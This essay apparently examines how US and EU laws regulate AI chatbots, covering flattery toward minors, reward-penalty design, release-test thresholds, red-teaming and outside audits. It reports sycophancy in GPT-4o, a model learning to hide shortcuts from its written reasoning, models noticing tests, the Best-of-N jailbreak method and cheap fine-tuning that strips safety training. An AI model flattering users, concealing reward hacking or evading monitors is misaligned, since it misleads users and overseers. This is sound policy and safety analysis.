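Connecticut's legislators considered a much stricter test. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, quoted a version of the bill that banned offering a companion to anyone under 18 if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" encouraging self-harm and other listed behaviour. Tobey and colleagues still described the law this way in September. But the final text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), lets an operator offer a companion to minors if the operator has taken preventive measures that meet or exceed industry standards.

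The change matters a great deal for a language model, because the model gives every next token a probability above zero and so, strictly speaking, can produce any sentence. The word "foreseeable" doesn't help much, because every developer can foresee that someone will eventually get a bad reply. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test in 2025. In his veto message, as quoted by the California Legislature, he wanted an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

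Connecticut's final wording has the opposite weakness. If "industry standards" means what most companies do, companies set the legal minimum, and it stays low if they all do little. The wording might work better if a standards body wrote a test for flattery, but Europe's experience with accuracy standards suggests this could take years.

Colorado's draft rules have the wording closest to training. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) describes a duty to stop chatbots from "formulating, structuring, or optimizing a response" in ways that mimic emotional dependence or cut minors off from help in the real world. An engineer could read "optimizing" as a reference to the training objective. But the object of the verb is a response, and developers optimise a model across millions of responses. A regulator could probably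 use the phrase against a company that rewarded dependence on purpose. It is less clear that it covers a company that rewarded user satisfaction and got dependence as a side effect. (Colorado also limits "rewards" for minors, but these are points that a service gives its users to keep them engaged.)

### From a statute to a reward

A company that wants its model to flatter less has roughly four ways to put the rule into practice.

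A company can write a behaviour specification, a document that describes how the model should respond. Staff then write example replies that follow it, and the company fine-tunes the model on them. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, has included an instruction not to be sycophantic since early 2025.

The company can also change its preference labels. People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns scores r that predict their choices:

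P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of raters prefer a flattering reply A to another reply B, the reward model learns to score A about ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher, and training makes flattery more common. If new instructions to raters lower that share to 40%, B scores 0.41 higher instead. These instructions have to overcome a real preference. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people tend to prefer replies that match their own views, and sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

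A more direct method is to subtract a penalty from the reward. This requires a second model that scores how flattering each reply is.

Finally, the company can leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a program that sorts replies into acceptable and unacceptable before the child sees them. If the classifier flags a reply, the model generates another. This method is the easiest to add or remove. But the classifier needs the whole conversation to judge whether praise is deserved, and dependence may develop over weeks in which no single reply looks wrong.

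### A worked example

Suppose a 15-year-old shows a chatbot an essay with a good opening and a weak ending. Reply A calls the essay brilliant and briefly suggests a better ending. Reply B praises the opening and explains what is wrong with the ending. The company scores replies with

reward = helpfulness − λ × flattery

where λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. Reply A scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.60 for flattery. Reply B scores 0.65 and 0.10.

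Without a penalty, A wins by 0.05. B wins if 0.65 − 0.10λ > 0.70 − 0.60λ, which simplifies to λ > 0.1.

No statute gives a value for λ, and a value would be useless without a definition of the flattery score. Suppose another company's scoring model is less sensitive and gives A only 0.30 for flattery, while B still gets 0.10. B then gets the higher reward only if λ is greater than 0.25. If a regulator required λ = 0.2, both companies could comply even though the first would reward the honest reply more and the second the flattering one.

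The higher reward doesn't make a model choose B every time, either. Many developers add a term to the objective that keeps the model close to its starting point, so that it doesn't chase the reward at the expense of everything else. The ideal result of such training gives each reply a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward/β)

where β (beta) sets how strongly the term holds the model back. Take β = 0.1, and add a curt reply C that only lists the essay's faults, with 0.50 for helpfulness and zero for flattery. If the three replies start out equally likely, the trained model gives them this often:

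| λ | A, flattering | B, honest and kind | C, curt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 62% | 37% |
| 2 | less than 0.01% | 38% | 62% |

At λ = 0.2, B has a higher reward than A, but the model still flatters the student about a third of the time. A large penalty almost eliminates flattery, but it also penalises the small amount of praise in B, and the model becomes curt.

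These numbers are invented, but real developers face the same choice, and the two main statutes give them different incentives. A company that fears a penalty for flattery "at any point" in New York has a reason to choose λ = 2 and accept a colder chatbot. California's rule against "excessive" praise leaves room for a λ of about 0.5. California's approach seems better for the student, who needs to learn that the opening was good, but a New York prosecutor would have less trouble proving a violation.

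### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

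In the essay example, with λ = 0.2, A's reward is 0.58 and B's is 0.63. Suppose the company adds a term for user ratings with weight μ, and users rate A at 0.9 and B at 0.6. A again has the higher reward if 0.3μ is greater than 0.05, which means μ is greater than about 0.17. A law that fixed only λ would not prevent this, because the company has not changed λ. A regulator would need to know every term in the reward and its weight, and to check again whenever the company added a term.

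OpenAI had also written its rule against sycophancy into the Model Spec before releasing the update. A written rule affects a model only through the training the company builds on it, and other parts of the model's training can outweigh the rule.

The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence against the good results, and it released the update. It later promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

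Adam's Law would require a new risk assessment for an update that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. It's unclear whether a change in tone would count. If it does, the operator would have to look for evidence of covered harms before release. Such a requirement might have drawn more attention to the doubts of OpenAI's testers. But the law doesn't require a particular test, so an operator could repeat OpenAI's mistake and still file a complete assessment.

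### Measuring flattery and dependence

Researchers can measure flattery by comparing a model with people. A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct on average 49% more often than human respondents did. In the study's experiments, participants who had a single conversation with a sycophantic model were less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair it, and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted the flattering model more and wanted to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

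A model's behavior in a single reply is a poor predictor of its behavior in a long conversation. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (Jiseung Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models by having simulated users disagree with them over several turns. It measured how soon each model gave up its position and how often it changed sides. Training models to be good chat partners made them give in more, while larger models and those trained to reason at length gave in less.

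Memory can make a model more agreeable too. Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). Models given a memory profile of the user generally became more likely to agree with that user, with an increase of 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports California's decision to switch off memory across conversations by default, and it suggests that companies testing only fresh conversations will underestimate flattery. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the methods still apply.

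Dependence is harder to measure because it is a change in the user. StateScoop describes an MIT Media Lab study from March 2025 that followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked more, so the correlation can't show that the chatbot made them lonely.

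OpenAI has tried to measure how well its models respond to emotional reliance. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It defined how the model should respond to them and reported that an updated GPT-5 did so in 97% of difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. This is strong evidence that training can change how a model responds to attached users, at least on the developer's own test, but it doesn't show that those users became less dependent. Clinicians who judged replies in these sensitive areas agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a careful definition leaves many replies in dispute.

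### A penalty that missed its target

Penalising bad behaviour can also teach a model to hide it. Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely* (October 2026). During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning, the notes the model produces before it answers. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, meaning getting the reward without doing the task properly.

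Under the penalty, shortcuts that the model openly discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure alone would have suggested that the penalty worked. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar result in 2025. They penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and it learned to cheat without writing down its intentions.

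A flattery penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose the scoring model has learned to recognise flattery mainly by words such as "brilliant" and "amazing". Training will then teach the chatbot to avoid those words. The chatbot may still agree with a 15-year-old's plan to drop out of school, and even do so more often, because agreement without compliments gets no penalty. An inspector reading the company's records would see a penalty in the code and a steadily falling flattery score.

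Under California's risk assessment, an operator can train a model against a flattery scorer and then report that same scorer's results. The assessment would be considerably more useful if it required the operator to compare those results with a measure that training doesn't use, such as a second scoring model or a group of human judges. If the first score falls while the second stays the same, the model has learned to satisfy the scorer without flattering less.

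### What happened to the four-fifths rule

In 1978, US federal agencies attached a number to a vague duty in discrimination law. Under their guidelines, they would generally treat a hiring process as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If an employer selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.70, which is evidence of adverse impact. The agencies meant the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still be unlawful, and an employer can defend a larger one by showing that its test is related to the job.

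Machine learning researchers could use the rule almost as it stood. Michael Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, developed ways to test data against it and to alter the data so that models trained on them would pass. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues built a similar limit into the training objective in 2017. Training then looks for the model with the lowest prediction error among those whose selection rates satisfy

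(lowest group's rate) / (highest group's rate) ≥ 0.8

In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen argued that researchers had mistaken one early step in a disparate impact case for the whole case. A model can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still discriminate unlawfully.

The number can also conflict with another reasonable idea of fairness. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 500 are suitable in group 1 and 200 in group 2. The model selects 80% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable people in both groups, so its error rates are equal.

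| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable people selected | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| Total selected | 450 (45%) | 240 (24%) |

The ratio of selection rates is 24/45, or 0.53, which is below 0.8. To reach 0.8 without changing group 1's results, the company has to select 360 people from group 2, 120 more than before. Only 40 suitable people in that group remain unselected, so at least 80 of the additional people are unsuitable. The model would then select at least 20% of the unsuitable people in group 2, but only 10% of those in group 1. For equal selection rates, it would have to select 450 people from group 2, including at least 250 unsuitable people, or 31% of the unsuitable people in that group.

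Better engineering can't remove this conflict. If t is the share of suitable people the model selects, f is the share of unsuitable people it selects, and b is the share of a group that is suitable, the group's selection rate is tb + f(1 − b). With the same t and f for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is

(t − f) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the gap between 45% and 24%. The gap is zero only if the groups have equal shares of suitable people or if the model can't tell suitable people from unsuitable ones. A company also can't be sure what b is, because its records of who was "suitable" may reflect the prejudices of earlier managers.

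Since 1991, federal law has also prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. The most obvious way to meet the four-fifths rule, lowering the pass mark for one group, may therefore be illegal.

Even so, the number has been useful because an employer, a regulator and a rejected applicant can all calculate the same ratio and then argue about what it means. Lawmakers could do something similar for flattery by comparing a chatbot with people, as the Stanford researchers did. Their result amounts to a ratio of 1.49. A regulator could test chatbots on conversations that the companies had not seen and investigate any that scored above, say, 1.2. The regulator would have to treat that figure only as a reason to look further, since companies would soon learn to train for it.

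### Free speech and overreach

Opponents of the chatbot laws have a serious constitutional argument. New York's act restricts a chatbot's "personal opinions", its flattery and its emotional appeals, which a court can identify only by reading what the chatbot wrote. US courts are usually very suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies behind it showed correlation but not causation. The MIT study of loneliness has the same weakness. The Stanford experiments are better evidence of cause, but their participants were adults.

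NetChoice, a trade association, announced on 13 November that it is already suing New York over a related law, which requires social media services to display warnings written by the government (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It argues that the law forces websites to speak for the state. NetChoice could make a similar argument against California's requirement that chatbots regularly remind children they are talking to an AI, though courts tend to be more tolerant of plain factual notices.

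Defenders can reply that these are rules about product safety. They can argue that a chatbot has no opinions of its own to express, and that a company that trains it to be agreeable is making a design choice, much like choosing an endless feed. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech, but they are beginning to face the question in lawsuits over chatbot design. The reply would be stronger for a law on training than for a law on outputs, because a ban on, for example, rewarding a model for the time children spend with it would restrict no particular message. But such a ban would also be easier to evade, because a company could reward user satisfaction instead and get much the same behaviour.

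A separate objection is that companies can't tell what the law prohibits. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In California, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called the June draft too prescriptive, and another group warned of disproportionate costs for startups. The legislature partly addressed the concern about costs by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the law's audits until 2032.

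New York's list seems to cover some harmless or useful behaviour. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson suggests it is a human character, which the act prohibits with minors. A tutor that presents itself as a teacher may be claiming "an authority figure role". The most worrying case is the ban on using information about a child's health from an earlier session. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the act bars the chatbot from taking them into account on Tuesday, with no exception for her safety. California's restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

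Supporters of the New York act think the simulated relationship is itself the danger, so a narrower list would not address it. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul promised at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". Hochul also described a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, more than 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed it.

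Their concern is a good reason to prohibit a chatbot from posing as a child's girlfriend, which a company can test for fairly easily, but a weaker reason to prohibit all flattery without defining it. New York's attorney general may issue rules to carry out the act, and those rules could include examples of prohibited flattery and a way to measure it. They probably can't add the missing exception for a child's safety, which would take an amendment.

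## What must a model pass before release, and what do the tests prove?

Lawmakers can more easily require developers to test a finished model than regulate the reward used to train it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set their thresholds before testing, and laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish theirs. None of these laws specifies a numerical threshold, so in practice the developer chooses what counts as a pass. A model that passes may still fail thousands of times a day, or fail when someone repeatedly tries to get around its safeguards.

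### Who sets the threshold?

Article 9 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's July 2026 version, requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers must also reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't say who judges this, so the provider does. Where an outside body must assess the product, as with many medical devices, that body can challenge the provider's choice. The accuracy rule in Article 15 doesn't set a required level either, so the company with the hiring model could not tell whether 94% was enough.

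The requirement that thresholds be "prior defined" is useful. If the hiring company measures 94% accuracy and only then adopts a threshold of 93%, its model could not have failed the test. The Act requires dated and signed test reports, but the company dates them itself. An inspector could be more confident that the threshold came first if the company had to lodge it with someone else before the test.

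"Probabilistic" could mean at least two things. Suppose the company decides that its model may make wrong decisions about at most 5% of applicants, and tests it on 1,000 applications. The company could pass any model that makes 50 mistakes or fewer, but a model with a true error rate of 6% would pass about one time in ten. Or it could require 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, which would allow at most 38 mistakes. That is safer for applicants, but a model with a true error rate of 4%, which is good enough, would fail about 59% of the time. A larger test would make it less likely that a bad model passes or a good one fails. Article 9 doesn't settle which reading is right or how large the test should be.

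Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties, detailed mostly in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025). Under the Code, a developer defines risk tiers for each serious danger, such as help with biological weapons. The tiers are based on measurable capabilities and must include at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer also writes acceptance criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the full assessment just before release must compare each risk with these tiers and quantify a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests and safeguards.

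The margin matters because tests often underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it solves 50% of a set of laboratory problems. Its new model solves 44%, but better prompting later raised earlier models' scores by about eight points. With a ten-point margin, the developer would treat the tier as reached at 40% and add safeguards now. The Code requires developers to justify their tiers and margins to the EU's AI Office, but they choose both themselves.

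California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company with a very high threshold complies as long as it publishes the threshold and keeps to it.

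New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, now works in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have let a court disagree with the developer about what was safe enough. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's.

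Defenders of this approach argue that nobody yet knows the right thresholds, and that publication lets outsiders compare companies and complain about lax ones. That's a fair argument for a first law, but a company can satisfy such a law with a well-organised document. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, but said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

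### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards.

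The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests with lower alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. An internal body reviews the safety case before release.

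Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie each capability threshold to a fixed set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, keeping capability thresholds but replacing the general promise to pause with narrower commitments, public risk reports and a published plan for improving its safeguards. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would do little if less careful developers carried on. A regulator enforcing SB 53 can hold a company to its published framework, but the company may rewrite the framework to remove an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

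These thresholds sometimes lead companies to add safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Companies also stop releases. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. US law would have required the halt only if OpenAI's own framework required it.

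### One release, followed through its report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, shortly before it rewrote its policy. It published a system card, a long report on the model's tests. One threshold in the policy then in force was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If the model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

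Anthropic had automatic tests for this threshold, mostly programming and machine learning tasks with numerical cutoffs. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they no longer helped rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic reported the scores for completeness but based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. None thought it could, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

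This was an opinion poll of 16 people whose employer wanted to release the model, and an outsider can't repeat it. Still, it seems reasonable to ask people who work with a model every day, and they may have noticed weaknesses that a programming test misses. Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one it would have had to write if the model had crossed the threshold, and judged the risk "very low but not negligible".

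Anthropic had written down its metrics and thresholds in advance, as Article 9 will require for high-risk systems, but the model's capabilities exceeded what they could measure. A law that only requires thresholds to exist doesn't address this problem. A regulator could require developers to replace a test before models reach its maximum score, though good replacements are slow and expensive to build.

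### What a clean result shows

The rule from the clinic's chatbot test, that n clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, applies to any release test made up of random, independent trials. For a service that handles ten million requests a day:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a day that this still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
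| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be far lower. A single threshold for "harmful outputs" makes little sense, because whether 10,000 failures a day would be acceptable depends on the kind of failure. Clumsy compliments at that rate would not matter much, but replies encouraging suicide would be a disaster.

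Developers usually have another model grade the answers, because people can't read 300,000 of them, so the results also depend on how well the grader detects failures. If it detects only 80% of harmful answers and its mistakes are random, finding no failures in 3,000 trials limits the true rate to 0.125% rather than 0.1%. The problem is much bigger if the grader consistently misses one kind of harm, because no number of trials will reveal it.

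Testing many versions of a model can make the one that passes look better than it is. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 versions that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can then release that version with a perfect test result. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers normally try many versions. An inspector should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested and run a new set of trials on the chosen one.

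The trials must also resemble what users will do, but a new product has no users yet, so developers often take requests from an older model's traffic. This works well unless the new model has a new ability, such as controlling a computer, that leads people to use it differently.

### Attackers don't choose at random

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) tested a program that kept changing the capital letters and scrambling the spelling of a harmful request until the model answered. With up to 10,000 variations per request, it succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced both models and improved their defences, but repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance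 of success.

Skilled attackers learn from each refusal and share what works, so an attack that random testing never finds may work every time once somebody discovers it. Developers therefore hire people to attack their models before release. When 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's input and output filters, none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a revised version that refused fewer harmless requests. Within a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

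The first result was still useful because it showed that breaking the filters took a lot of skilled work, which deters most people. But it has no equivalent of 3/n. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the attacks people might invent, so we can't use 3,000 hours without success to calculate the probability of success in the next 3,000. A regulator can at most specify how much effort the testers should make, what skills and tools they should have, and how serious a successful attack has to be to stop the release.

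Article 9's thresholds suit some systems better than others. Most applicants harmed by a bad hiring model did nothing to provoke its mistakes, so a random sample of applications measures the harm fairly well. A random sample is less useful for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the risk comes from a few users who will choose their questions carefully.

### The same model, a different score

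A model's score depends heavily on the test set-up. Testers decide which tools the model may use, how long it may work, how many attempts it gets, and which instructions and software it runs with. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of machine learning code run faster. With an experimental set-up, it made the code 427 times faster, well above the threshold of 300. With Anthropic's standard set-up, it achieved less than half that speedup, which is below the threshold.

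Developers should test for dangerous abilities with the best set-up they can build, because users will keep improving theirs after release. They should test safeguards in the product people will use, because a chatbot may be well protected in the company's own app while business customers get the same model without the app's filters. A test report must describe the set-up to support a claim about dangerous abilities or safeguards.

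A good result is also weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently with real users.

### When is an update a new product?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A different company that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Medical regulators already approve some software updates this way.

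The definition is easy to apply when the purpose changes, as when the hiring company starts using its model to decide whom to dismiss. It is harder to apply when the company fine-tunes the model on another year of applications, because nobody can tell from the new data whether the model still meets the accuracy and bias requirements. The company has to test the updated model to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

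Small changes can also add up without any one looking substantial. Suppose the hiring model starts at 94% accuracy, the threshold is 93%, and each of five updates lowers its true accuracy by 0.3 points. In a test of 2,000 applications, a 0.3-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The company can compare every version with the one before it and find no significant change each time, but after the fifth update the model's accuracy is 92.5%, below the threshold. The company would do better to compare each update with the version it originally assessed, and to apply the full threshold every time.

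The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's large pretraining run, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards, as part of the same model. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and "before key decisions". A developer therefore can't escape its duties by calling an update minor. But the guidelines don't define a key decision. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o flatter its users, might not have seemed like a key decision until users complained.

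Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. This spares small firms, such as a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its letters, from writing documentation for a model they didn't build. But computing power is a poor measure of a modification's danger. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20.

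California's SB 53 requires a report on testing for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but leaves each company to explain in its own framework when a modification is substantial. The state's companion chatbot law has a similar trigger for its risk assessments.

A developer that changes its product each week can't practically repeat every test after every update. A workable rule would require a small set of tests on every version, and a full assessment when any result moves by more than an agreed amount or the model gets a new tool. The developer would still need occasional surprise tests, because a fixed set only detects changes that somebody expected.

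### Outside checks

In the United States, outside checking of frontier models is mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a release. In September, a coalition was still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing these models, according to *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

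On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The controls should monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

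In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

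Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards have to exist. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write. Unless somebody publishes common rules, the accord's auditors will compare each company's controls with that company's own standards. They may find that a company ignores its rules, which would be useful to know, but they will have no basis for objecting that the rules are weak.

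Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected more broadly, telling Rugaber and colleagues that it was a mistake to put "so much faith in self-policing" and pointing to recent hacking incidents involving AI models. But Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, so it could be a useful trial if the results become public.

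Evaluators who test these models have complained more about access than about missing standards. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It found no flagrant misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often generated remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could learn little more without new experiments, which would take too long to develop. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on schedule.

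METR had more access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It could read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model, but METR could not check most of the answers. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

Some researchers want auditors to have access to the model's weights as well. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send questions to a model will miss failures that are easier to find with the weights. With them, an auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to break a safeguard, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability is merely hidden. Developers worry that this access could leak the weights, their most valuable property. The paper suggests that auditors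 could work on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs these tests without handing over the weights.

An auditor whom the company selects and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, which the law limits with independence rules and liability for negligent audits. None of the five dated commitments under the accord gives the auditor a minimum level of access or a right to publish its findings.

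## What counts as an adequate safeguard under the EU ban on AI sexual-abuse imagery?

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers apps made for this purpose, and it can also cover a general image generator or chatbot if its provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The law gives examples of safeguards but sets no maximum failure rate, so a provider whose safeguards stop 99% of forbidden requests can't tell from the text whether that is enough.

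### The Grok images

Apps that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes had circulated for years before the EU acted. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, drew more attention than any other product. In the winter of 2025–26, users had it edit photos of women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis.

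According to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The group extrapolated from a sample and counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. X restricted Grok's image editing on 14 January 2026.

By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, had opened an investigation. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. That law is better suited to platforms that spread illegal images than to apps that generate an image for a single user.

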